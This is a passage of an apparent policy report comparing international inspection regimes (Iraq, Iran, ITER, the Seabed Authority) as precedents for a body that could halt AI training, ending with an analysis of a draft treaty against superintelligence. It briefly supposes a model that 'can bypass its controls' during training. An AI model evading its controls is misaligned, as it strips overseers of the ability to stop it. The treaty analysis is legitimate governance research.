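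American officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, with some justification, because the same organizations guarded both the weapons and the regime. Buchanan and Krasno record that by 1996 UNSCOM had worked out that the security services and the Special Republican Guard were hiding weapons documents. UNSCOM could not look for those documents without learning about the people who protected the president. But Iraqi officials had good reason to fear what Washington would do with that knowledge, and the air strikes confirmed their fear.

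The disclosures justified part of Iraq's complaint, but they do not prove that nationality was its real reason for refusing inspection. A government with banned weapons to hide would have objected to competent inspectors from anywhere. Excluding Americans would not have solved the problem either, because a Swede or a Brazilian could have installed the same equipment. The problem was who received the recordings. The United States had a similar worry in 1985, that secrets would reach Moscow through Warsaw Pact judges.

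### UNMOVIC, a new staff for the same task

The Amorim panel had to propose how to get inspectors back into Iraq. Of its 20 members, 14 came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so it was unlikely to condemn the old system, but its recommendations addressed most of the complaints. The panel wanted the UN to employ more of the staff directly and to limit its use of experts supplied free by governments. Staff should come from many countries, but only so far as competence and impartiality allowed. Governments could pass intelligence to the inspectors but should get none in return.

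In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became its chairman. His organizational plan (United Nations, 2000) made most staff UN employees. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids such employees to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. The plan also called for recruitment from "the broadest possible geographical base". By then about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs.

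| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed the professional staff | Governments, which lent them | Mainly the UN |
| Commissioners | Mostly technical experts, many from countries with advanced weapons | Experts and diplomats from a wider range of countries |
| Final decisions on inspections | Executive chairman | Executive chairman |

A College of Commissioners advised Blix and reviewed his reports before they went to the Security Council. UN officials chose its 16 appointed members for political and geographical balance, according to McMahon (2000). Each of the Security Council's five permanent members had a national on the College. Rice's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* lists the American as working for the State Department, the Russian and the Chinese for their foreign ministries, the Briton for the Ministry of Defence, and the Frenchwoman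 for the Atomic Energy Commission.

These five had strong reasons to represent their governments. But the College could only advise, and Blix said he would make all final decisions. Their governments therefore had people who could observe the work but not stop it. Iraq did not get the same reassurance, because no Arab country, including Iraq, had a national on the College.

The reforms did not persuade Iraq to admit the inspectors. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that the resolution creating UNMOVIC fell short of Iraq's "legitimate demand to lift the embargo". Under the resolution, if Iraq cooperated for 120 days, the Council could suspend sanctions for another 120 days, and then renew the suspension for as long as progress continued. But the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Replaces UNSCOM; Paves Way for Inspections, Sanctions Relief* points out that any permanent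 member could veto a renewal. The United States could therefore block a renewal by itself, even if Blix's staff were independent and gave Iraq a good report. This gave Iraq less reason to care who the inspectors were.

Iraq could also expect to get away with refusing. Russia, France and China had abstained on the resolution, and Russia's ambassador said his country would not help impose it by force. In March 2000 Duelfer, who had by then left UNSCOM, told American senators that Iraq saw no strong consensus in the Council and so would not comply.

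### Why Iraq let the inspectors in

The situation changed in the autumn of 2002, when the United States threatened war. On 12 September President George W. Bush challenged the UN to enforce its resolutions on Iraq. Four days later Iraq wrote to Annan that inspectors could return without conditions. Congress authorised an invasion in October, and on 8 November the Security Council, including Syria, its only Arab member, voted 15–0 to give Iraq a final chance to disarm. Inspections resumed on 27 November, after a break of nearly four years.

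The threat of invasion can explain why Iraq gave way that week, but UNMOVIC's staffing rules cannot, because they had been the same since 2000. Annan and Arab governments had also urged Iraq to accept, which may have made it easier to back down, but they had urged this before without success.

In November 1997, Iraq took back UNSCOM, including its American inspectors, under military pressure and with a Russian promise about sanctions. This is evidence against the view that the reforms were necessary but not sufficient, and that Iraq would have refused UNSCOM even under threat of war, though it does not rule it out. The wider recruitment also did not end Iraqi suspicion. In January 2003, Saddam Hussein accused UNMOVIC's inspectors of intelligence work but let them continue.

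After his capture, Saddam gave an FBI interrogator another explanation for the years of refusal. He said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about American punishment for keeping inspectors out. As a prisoner, he had reasons to flatter his own judgement, but the account is plausible because Iraq and Iran had fought for eight years in the 1980s. If it is true, no choice of inspectors would have satisfied him, because any honest public report would have revealed Iraq's weakness to Iran.

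### An order obeyed and findings ignored

UNMOVIC issued something close to a halt order. In February 2003 its missile experts found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than 150 kilometres. Blix told Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March. Iraq disputed the finding but started on that day, and had destroyed about 70 missiles by the time the inspectors left.

Iraq obeyed this order although it had no national on the body that gave it, and it gave up working weapons while an American invasion force was assembling in Kuwait. Like Poland's retreat in the forest, this refutes the strict claim that a state obeys only a body on which it has a member. But Iraq was under extreme threat, and few designers of an AI treaty would want to depend on such a threat for compliance.

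The inspectors' other findings mattered less. In January Blix had told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and American officials often quoted him. On 7 March he reported better cooperation and estimated that the remaining tasks would take months. ElBaradei told the same meeting that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The inspectors withdrew two days later, and the invasion began on 20 March.

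After the invasion, an American-led survey, which Duelfer came to head, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme. The inspectors had been closer to the truth than the American government, which had dismissed them. The American position still had some basis, because before the invasion Iraq had not explained what had happened to many of its old chemical and biological weapons, and the Council had required full cooperation at once.

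Inspectors have to convince both the government they inspect and the governments that rely on their reports. The UN designed UNMOVIC largely to answer complaints about American influence, but the United States then disregarded its work. The American on UNMOVIC's College of Commissioners had only an advisory role and did not prevent this. The US government's stated objections concerned Iraq's honesty and the limits of inspection, not the inspectors' nationality. By March 2003, it had probably decided to go to war regardless of what the inspectors reported.

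A safety body would face the same two audiences. If its inspectors reported that the laboratory had stopped training and the host's rival didn't believe them, the rival might restart its own work.

### Iran's right to refuse an inspector

The Security Council imposed UNSCOM's inspections on Iraq as a condition of the ceasefire. Inspection in Iran rests on a treaty that Iran chose to join, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. A separate safeguards agreement between each state and the agency sets out the details of the checks. Iran's agreement, the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), took effect in May 1974.

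Iran's agreement with the IAEA follows a standard model, under which the agency needs a state's consent before assigning an inspector there. The state can object when the agency proposes an inspector or at any time afterward, without giving a reason, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the IAEA's head can take the matter to the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors.

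States probably would not admit foreign inspectors to their most sensitive sites without the right to reject some of them. That right lets a government keep out a suspected spy without proving the suspicion in public, which might reveal its own intelligence.

The right also lets a state filter inspectors by nationality. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to limit its programme in return for relief from sanctions, and said it would generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. The United States had no such relations with Iran, but it joined the deal even though the inspection teams would include no Americans. This is good evidence that a powerful state can rely on inspectors without having its own nationals among them, although the United States also had spies, satellites and a place on the IAEA's board. When President Trump left the deal in 2018, he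 complained about its expiry dates, Iran's missiles and access to military sites.

Iran had used its right to refuse inspectors against large groups before. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it, Iran barred 38 inspectors. Its refusals in 2023 did more damage, although they involved fewer people.

On 16 September 2023 Iran, which had recently excluded one IAEA inspector, withdrew its consent for several more. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Rafael Grossi (2023), who heads the IAEA, said that Iran had in effect removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. He described their knowledge of uranium enrichment as unique. Enrichment produces reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for bombs, so Iran had excluded the people best able to notice something wrong at its most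 sensitive plants.

The Iranian news agency Tasnim reported that the inspectors were French and German, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*. Seed Daily carried a report from the news agency AFP in which a diplomatic source said Iran had barred eight inspectors, including French and German nationals.

Iran gave two different reasons for excluding inspectors. SpaceWar's *Iran's inspector exclusion 'extreme, unjustified'* (2023) reports that Iran called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. The head of Iran's nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, said in October that the inspectors themselves had "politically oriented agendas".

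The timing fits retaliation better. Two days before the withdrawals, France, Germany and Britain had announced that they would keep sanctions that were due to end that October. Eslami had also told Grossi in September not to expect progress on a separate monitoring agreement until sanctions were lifted (Davenport, 2023, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*). If Iran meant to punish European governments, it mattered little whether a French inspector answered to Paris or was entirely independent. Employing inspectors under rules of independence, as UNMOVIC did, does not protect them from being rejected in retaliation against their governments.

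Grossi condemned the withdrawals but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted them. The Board took no action when it met that November. In June 2024 it called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals, according to IAEA (2024). In November 2024 Iran offered only to consider accepting four experienced inspectors.

### From some inspectors to nearly all of them

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Later that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a law its parliament had passed. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

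A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. In June the IAEA said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. On 9 September the Board voted 23–3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any action.

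By 19 November inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in the previous quarter the inspectors had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA did not know what had happened to all of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran held before the first attacks, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

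None of Iran's stated conditions for access concerns the inspectors' nationality. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran would admit nobody to the damaged sites until its terms were met and the war had ended permanently. He also suspected that the request for inspections was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Two weeks later Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

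Gharibabadi's suspicion resembles Iraq's after December 1998, and changing the inspectors' nationalities would not resolve it. The United States sits on the board to which the IAEA reports, so it would receive findings about a bombed plant's condition even if every inspector were Chinese.

Iran has stayed in the treaty, and its foreign ministry maintains that it still meets its obligations. Grossi disagrees. He told the Security Council in October that access was Iran's "legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In 2023 he could say only that Iran had used a right it had in a damaging way.

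### Changing the whole staff or refusing individuals

The UN's remedy in Iraq left the choice of inspectors to Blix. He could hire anyone he thought competent, and Iraq could not remove even his best experts because of their nationality. But the UN lost much of UNSCOM's experience by replacing its staff, and Iraq still refused access until it faced invasion. The clearest benefit was the sound reporting UNMOVIC produced once it got in, though the inspectors who had stayed on from UNSCOM deserve some of the credit.

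Iran's right of refusal is much easier to use. A government can exclude one person it distrusts while inspections continue, and a safety body might have to offer such a right to get states to join. But even a few refusals can weaken inspections. If ten people understand a plant well and the host refuses four, the agency can send four replacements and still lose much of its ability to detect cheating. Every refusal is lawful, and other governments can't easily say which one went too far. The IAEA's model leaves that judgement to the Board, which is made up of governments and did not act at its first opportunity. The problem would be worse at AI training sites if most qualified inspectors were American or Chinese, because each country could lawfully exclude the other's experts.

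The treaty banning chemical weapons limits refusals more strictly. A state receives a list of inspectors in advance and has 30 days to reject names. It can reject someone after that, but the rejection only takes effect 30 days later, and once the state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. A safety body could also cap the number of refusals and keep a refused inspector in place until an equally skilled replacement arrived. The host could still exclude a suspected spy, but it might have to wait a few weeks.

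Butler's response in 1997 suggests a harsher rule, under which the whole team leaves if the host expels one nationality. Iraq could not have inspections without Americans, and it soon took them back, though the embargo and the threat of military force also gave it reasons to. A host that wanted no inspections could use the rule to remove the whole team by expelling one inspector. The IAEA kept its remaining inspectors in Iran after September 2023, and until June 2025 they could still report how much enriched uranium Iran was producing.

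## Halting power in joint projects: the ITER fusion reactor and the International Seabed Authority

Rival powers jointly own ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and the host country inspects it, whereas Iraq and Iran had to let foreigners inspect national sites. In January 2022 France's nuclear regulator refused to let the next stage of assembly begin. No member outside Europe had a national on the regulator, yet all of them stayed in the project.

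The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, is nearly the opposite case. States share out its seats by region and economic interest. Its governing council can order a mining contractor to suspend work, but apparently never has.

### A French regulator over seven members

ITER's members are China, the European Union (EU), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. This membership makes it the closest existing parallel to the hypothetical AI laboratory. The reactor is a tokamak, which uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas inside a ring-shaped steel vessel so that atomic nuclei fuse. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the EU pays 45.6 per cent of the construction costs and the other six members pay 9.1 per cent each, mostly by supplying parts. Votes on ITER's governing council are weighted in roughly the same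 proportions, and many decisions, including the budget, need unanimity, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that draws partly on conversations with language models.

Whatever the outcome of these votes, Article 14 of ITER's founding treaty, which the ITER Organization quotes on its website, requires the project to observe the host state's laws on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. France, the host state, is not a party to the treaty because the EU joined on behalf of its members, so France signed a separate agreement with the ITER Organization in 2007. That agreement gives the site immunity from entry by French authorities but provides for further protocols on inspections.

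The regulator in 2022 was the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). The French president and the heads of the two chambers of parliament chose its five commissioners, who served single six-year terms and could not take instructions from the government. In 2025 ASN merged with its technical adviser to become ASNR.

ITER's members bargained over nationality when choosing a site and filling posts, but their deal gave nobody a seat on the French regulator. From 2003 to 2005 they were split between a site in France and one in Japan. Japan gave way in return for concessions that included a fifth of the staff posts and EU support for a Japanese director-general.

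### Why ASN refused permission

France authorized the reactor in 2012 subject to "hold points", stages at which work must wait until the regulator, ASN, approves the next step. According to ITER Organization's *Nuclear safety*, ASN lifted the first, for the foundation, in 2014 and the second in 2016. The third covers assembly of the reactor vessel. If ASN does nothing at a hold point, work stays stopped, whereas the Polish logging and mining would have continued if the EU court had not acted.

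In February 2021, ITER applied to start assembly, and ASN had a year to answer. ASN refused a week before the deadline, giving only technical reasons in a three-page letter, *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022).

Several of the issues concerned weight. The reactor building stands on a concrete slab 120 metres long, which rests on pads that absorb earthquakes. ASN had let ITER pour part of the slab in 2014 but asked it to prove, before installing any equipment, that the structure could bear the load. ITER could not yet prove this because it had not finished designing the heavy radiation shielding. Its model of the building also left out recent design changes, an extreme earthquake, and the places where the slab had come away from the pads.

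Others concerned radiation. ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its lifetime than its design maximum. Neutrons gradually make the surrounding materials radioactive, and ASN found that ITER's radiation maps did not account for this correctly. Finally, the first two of the vessel's nine sections had arrived slightly out of shape, so the planned methods of welding them and checking the welds might not work.

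The problems were connected because extra shielding would protect workers but add to the load on the slab. ASN asked ITER to explain how it would resolve any such conflict and suggested a thorough design review with outside experts.

In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, ITER's head of safety, Perrier (2022), described hold points as a customary part of nuclear regulation. He said this one barred ITER from welding the first two sections together, a step it considered irreversible. ITER lowered the first section into the reactor pit that May, which was consistent with this because a crane could lift it out again. In a broader letter, ASN said that assembly could not begin and urged ITER to do nothing to the misshapen sections that would be hard to reverse. An AI laboratory under a halt order might similarly keep preparing data and computers for its next training run, so the order should specify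 which preparations may continue.

### How much delay the hold caused

The hold was still in force more than four years later. In its report on 2025, ASNR wrote that assembly of the vessel needed its authorization and that ITER planned to apply again in 2026. The ITER Organization (2026) reported that it had placed six of the nine sections in the pit by the end of July 2026 and expected to position the last in 2027.

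ITER would have lost much of that time anyway. When ASN refused permission, ITER still needed months to prepare the second section for the pit. Before the end of 2022, ITER announced that the vessel sections needed repairs and that the roughly 23 kilometres of cooling pipes on the thermal shields had corrosion cracks. ASN said these defects stopped work on the tokamak in 2023. ITER lifted the first section back out that year and did not restart assembly until September 2024.

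ITER has given conflicting accounts of the hold. Perrier wrote in February 2022 that it had not affected the schedule so far. But *ITER Baseline* (2025), a presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, lists assembly as "halted in 2021 due to ASN raising major issue". The date is odd because the letter came in January 2022, though ASN may have raised the issue during its review. Perrier was writing before the welding was due and had reason to reassure the project's backers. Barabaschi, who became director-general later in 2022, had less reason to defend the old schedule, which he called unrealistic, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER director general promises 'realistic' project timeline*.

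The planned date for full fusion operation has slipped from 2035 to 2039, and the new schedule will cost the EU alone an extra €4.2 billion. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the extra cost to the defects, inflation and supply chains. Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022) also attributes delays to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Another Nuclear Engineering International report says negotiations with ASN also delayed the project, but gives no separate figure for them.

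Such a figure would be hard to calculate, because the misshapen sections were a reason for both the hold and the repairs. The hold may even have saved money, because repairing the first two sections would have been much harder if ITER had welded them together in 2022.

### Why the other members tolerated the hold

ASN and ITER mention no objection from a member government in their public accounts, although neither had much reason to publicize one. All seven members have stayed in the project, including Russia after it invaded Ukraine. ASN also turned down an application from a French director-general, Bernard Bigot, so it was not simply favouring a compatriot.

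The members had consented to French regulation in the treaty, years before anyone knew what ASN would stop. Advance consent does not guarantee compliance, however. Poland had also accepted the EU court's authority in advance, but kept the Turów mine open against the court's order. The ITER treaty sets stricter terms for leaving than the EU does. A member other than the EU may withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but still owes its share of the construction costs. By 2022 the United States or China could have left legally, but would have saved little.

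France's responsibility for the site explains why it insisted on its own rules better than it explains why its partners accepted them. The ITER Organization, as operator, is legally responsible for the plant under French law, but an accident would harm people in France first, and France has agreed to dismantle the reactor eventually. Its partners could hardly expect it to waive its safety laws. A country hosting an AI laboratory would have a weaker claim to decide alone, because a dangerous model could cause harm in any country.

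The technical criteria also helped, because ASN had set the conditions for the hold in 2013 and the members' own engineers could check its objections. ITER's later discoveries supported at least one of those objections. Perrier had called the defects in the vessel sections "limited", but they left gaps of up to two centimetres where the sections should have met, and technicians eventually rebuilt the edges.

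The regulator was also willing to change its rules when ITER made a good case. ITER argued that it could not yet prove the reactor safe for its whole lifetime, because some of the necessary facts could be learned only by running the reactor. ASN accepted a safety case in stages, but warned that ITER might build the machine and then fail to justify the later stages. In April 2026 ASNR agreed to exempt the vessel from rules for pressure equipment because magnetic forces, not coolant pressure, determine its design (ITER Organization, *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach*, 2026).

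ASNR has kept inspecting ITER, although such flexibility could become leniency towards a prestigious project on French soil. ASN had complained that in 2021 ITER failed to report defects in the vessel's welds, but in November 2025 ITER told the regulator about suspected fraud by a supplier of safety equipment. Inspectors examined the case nine days later and published their demands in ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 3 décembre 2025* (2025). Barabaschi (2025) writes in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* that the project's trust with the regulator has been re-established, although he has an interest in saying so.

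The low strategic stakes probably mattered more than any of this. ITER will not generate electricity, its members share the results, and a delay gives none of them an advantage over the others. The EU also loses the most money from a delay, so it is hard to believe that France invented a hazard to hurt its partners. France's warning was believable for the same reason that a warning from Kydd's sympathetic mediator is.

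ITER could not easily have defied ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator, because the reactor is hard to move and France controls the roads, the power supply and the police. Each section of the reactor vessel weighs about 1,100 tonnes with its magnets and shield. An AI laboratory, by contrast, could copy a partly trained model to another country in hours.

ITER therefore shows that partners with little at stake will accept a halt from the host's regulator, even when none of their nationals sit on it. In the hypothetical laboratory, the host wants to continue. ITER's arrangement would offer the other members no protection there, because the regulator that could stop the work belongs to the host. A regulator as independent of its government as France's ASN would help, but France never had a strong national interest in overriding ASN.

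### How the Seabed Authority can stop a mine

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the Seabed Authority control over minerals on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Companies and state agencies may explore there under a contract with the Authority if a member state sponsors them. The Authority's Council may issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. *Towards the abyss*, a report critical of deep-sea mining, cites this power as part of the Authority's duty to protect the ocean.

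Under the exploration rules, an emergency order takes several steps:

1. The Authority's Secretary-General learns of an incident and informs the contractor, its sponsoring state and the Authority's members. He or she may impose temporary measures for up to 90 days.
2. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, recommends what to do.
3. The Council considers the recommendation as a priority and decides whether to issue an order.
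4. If the contractor does not obey, the Council can arrange for someone else to take the necessary measures.

The Council has 36 members. Four come from the largest consumers of the minerals concerned, four from the largest investors in seabed mining, four from major exporters and six from developing countries with special interests. The other 18 seats balance the regions. If the Council cannot reach consensus, an order needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one of four chambers can block it. The consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber of four, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form the fourth.

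Three investor states could therefore block an order that the other 33 members supported, and investors are the states most likely to sponsor the mine in question. No single state has a veto, but a few with similar interests have something close to one. If they block the order, the temporary measures expire and mining continues.

Approving a contract is much easier than stopping one. When the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days. Deadlock therefore favours the contractor both before work starts and after something goes wrong.

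### The experts on the Commission

States nominate candidates for the Commission, and the Council elects them for five-year terms, renewable once. The convention asks for competence and integrity, along with fair geographical distribution and representation of special interests. The Council has let the Commission grow from the 15 members set in the convention to 41, which makes it easier to satisfy every region. Only 33 members took part in the first session of 2026, under a Norwegian chair and a Nigerian vice-chair, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* (2026). If a member leaves early, the Council must choose a successor from the same region or area of interest. In 2025 it held an election to fill a vacancy, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Selected Decisions and Documents 30th Session* (2026).

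Conservation groups and some researchers have criticized the Commission for having too few ecologists relative to geologists and lawyers, and for meeting mostly in private. The convention bars members from having a financial interest in seabed mining, but some have worked for national agencies that hold exploration contracts. Regional balance does not solve these problems. A German geologist and a Chinese geologist who each work for a state agency with a contract balance each other by nationality, but both might want mining to go ahead.

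Renewable terms add the same pressure as at the WTO's Appellate Body. The International Seabed Authority's *Draft decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (July 2026) stresses in one sentence the Commission's status as the Council's "subsidiary organ" and the importance of the Commission's independence. It also notes that the Commission's workload is increasing significantly.

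The Commission has less established science to rely on than ASN had. The Pacific news service PINA reports that in July 2026 the Commission pointed to significant gaps in the science needed to set environmental thresholds for mining. Without agreed thresholds, a contractor and the Council can easily disagree about whether harm is "serious".

### A power without a record

Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially under an Authority contract, so the Council has had little activity to suspend. The nearest cases to a suspension involve Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a contractor that the Pacific state of Nauru sponsors. In 2022 its mining test spilled water and sediment at the surface, but the Authority did not regard the harm as serious. The next year Greenpeace protesters boarded a ship working for NORI. The Secretary-General responded with a temporary emergency order for protesters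 to keep 500 metres away, which protected the contractor's work rather than halting it.

The power may be unused because contractors behave well for fear of it, because nothing serious has happened, or because Council members would never agree to use it, and the record would look the same in each case. China, Russia and India joined, which is some evidence that major states will accept such a power in principle. But they joined when commercial mining was decades away, under rules that gave them a good chance of blocking an order against their own contractors. Their membership is therefore weak evidence that they would obey an order or stay after receiving one.

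A milder use of the Authority's supervision has already led to litigation. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, after NORI's parent company sought American permission to mine outside the Authority's system. NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining, sued the Authority at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which notified Nauru of NORI's case on 5 June 2026 (ITLOS 2026). While the judges considered requests for interim measures, the Authority's lawyers advised the Commission to suspend consideration of matters the companies had raised (ITLOS 2026). On 18 July the judges let the inquiry continue but set procedural safeguards, a decision that Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, interprets as preserving the Authority's supervisory role. The Authority maintains that the inquiry remains in effect.

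The case shows how a contractor can delay even an investigation, whereas ASN faced no comparable lawsuit over its hold. It also shows the danger of leaving companies a route outside the system. A mining company can turn to the United States, which never joined the Authority, just as an AI developer might move to a country outside a treaty.

Forethought's note attributes the American absence from the Authority to the lack of weighted voting, but that is at most part of the explanation. A 1994 agreement reserved a seat in the Council's consumer chamber for the state with the largest economy at the time, which was the United States. With two allies in that chamber, it could have blocked any emergency order. Presidents of both parties have favoured joining, but opponents in the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, object to the loss of sovereignty and to paying the Authority a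 share of mining revenue.

The United States joined ITER with no seat on the French regulator, but stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which offered it a guaranteed seat. Neither choice depended mainly on who would order a halt. ITER offered the United States the full results of a costly experiment for about an eleventh of the construction cost, while many senators believed that American companies could mine the seabed without the Authority.

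## Nationality in draft agreements on advanced AI

Researchers have drafted agreements that would let an international body halt AI development, and they had to decide which countries would control it. No state has adopted any of these drafts, so they don't show whether governments would obey such a body. But they record what the researchers think the great powers would demand before joining, and their voting rules are precise enough to work out what each body could stop.

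### Two powers and a technical body

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that companies are on course to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, without knowing how to control it. Its researchers think this could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

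The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Anyone may carry out a run of fewer than 10²² operations, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish in about a week. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission and monitoring. The draft bans larger runs, with exceptions for uses such as medicine. That limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations.

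The treaty is governed by an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General does the daily work. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The articles on governance set no nationality quota for the technical staff.

Scher and colleagues argue for starting with the United States and China. These two countries lead the field, so a treaty without either would fail, and together they could persuade or pressure most other states to join. A small Council can also change the rules quickly. Neither power would trust the word of the other or of an international official, so each would run its own verification, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both. The aim is to give each power enough assurance while limiting its autonomy as little as possible.

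The argument for nationality balance depends on a member whom the losing government trusts. Scher and colleagues rely instead on giving each power the means to check and block the other.

### Easy to prevent, hard to pause

Before a monitored run can start, inspectors representing the United States and China must both be at the site and approve it in writing. Either may refuse or demand changes. During the run, the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. The Director-General can also tighten the limits at once when waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

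| Decision | Who has to agree | If either power refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run in the monitored range | American and Chinese inspectors | The run does not start |
| Pause a run under way | The technical body, with no veto from either power | The run can continue |
| Keep an emergency limit after thirty days | Both powers | The old limit returns |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Both powers | No inspection takes place |
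| Appoint a Director-General | Both powers | The post stays empty |

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory is in the United States and its training run falls within the monitored range. The inspectors approve the run. Three weeks later, the testers find that the model can bypass its controls. The technical body orders a pause, the United States vetoes the order, and the run continues. China's inspectors could have prevented the run by withholding their signatures, but they cannot end it because the draft requires their approval only before training starts.

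The Council's veto appears to cover an order to pause. One clause applies the veto to the technical body's "recommendations", and a lawyer could argue that an order to pause is more than a recommendation, but the next clause extends the veto to "decisions". The commentary confirms that any Council member can veto the technical body's rapid decisions.

The default therefore changes once training begins. One power's refusal is enough to stop a run beforehand, and enough to save it afterwards.

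A laboratory in France would be worse placed than one in the United States or China. It would need American and Chinese signatures to start a training run, and France could not veto a pause. Only a sympathetic power on the Council could keep the run going. The technical body's halt orders would therefore bind countries far from the frontier more firmly than the two closest to it.

The vetoes over starting a run could end all monitored training, because if the United States refused a Chinese run, China could refuse American runs in return. Scher and colleagues could accept that result because they want very little training to happen, but it would ruin a joint project to build AI. Han and Li's experiment with a Chinese judge suggests that an American government might also find a Chinese inspector's refusal hard to defend at home.

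### Limits that wear out

The treaty itself bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, so the ban applies without a vote and neither country can lift it alone. If those were the only dangerous runs, the gap in the power to pause would matter less.

But a fixed limit becomes looser as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would achieve what takes nine times as many today. The treaty also bans research into better training methods, which should slow this progress, but its drafters expect some to occur despite the ban. Someone therefore has to keep lowering the limit, and after thirty days that requires both powers to agree.

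If sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, 1,600 of them could perform 10²⁴ in about the same time, assuming the work divides evenly. A laboratory could wait out a thirty-day emergency limit and then finish its run in a week. Its government would only have to withhold its approval, as the United States did with appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body.

The drafters could change the default without changing the Council's membership, by keeping a pause in force until both powers agreed to lift it and an emergency limit until both agreed to relax it. Neither power could then free its own laboratory from a restriction by itself. But the technical body and one power could together keep the other's most advanced project stopped indefinitely, and either power might refuse to sign a treaty that allowed this. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the treaty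 suits their security and economic interests, which is probably why they chose the weaker rule.

MIRI's draft agreement models its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes the default. Under the convention, a state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it. In MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. If either agreed to an inspection, it would have to open the site within 24 hours, but it could still reject individual inspectors, a right that Iran used to weaken inspections of its nuclear plants.

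The Council also needs consensus to find that a state broke the treaty, so a great power can veto that finding as well as the pause and the inspection. The remaining recourse is an article on "Protective Actions", which lets states respond to illegal development with sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes when sanctions and other measures have failed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on force and consider deterrence central to the treaty's effectiveness. But the article is hard to apply to a vetoed pause, because a government that used its veto lawfully has not clearly broken any rule. Its rival would have to choose between accepting the training run and threatening a data centre on doubtful legal grounds.

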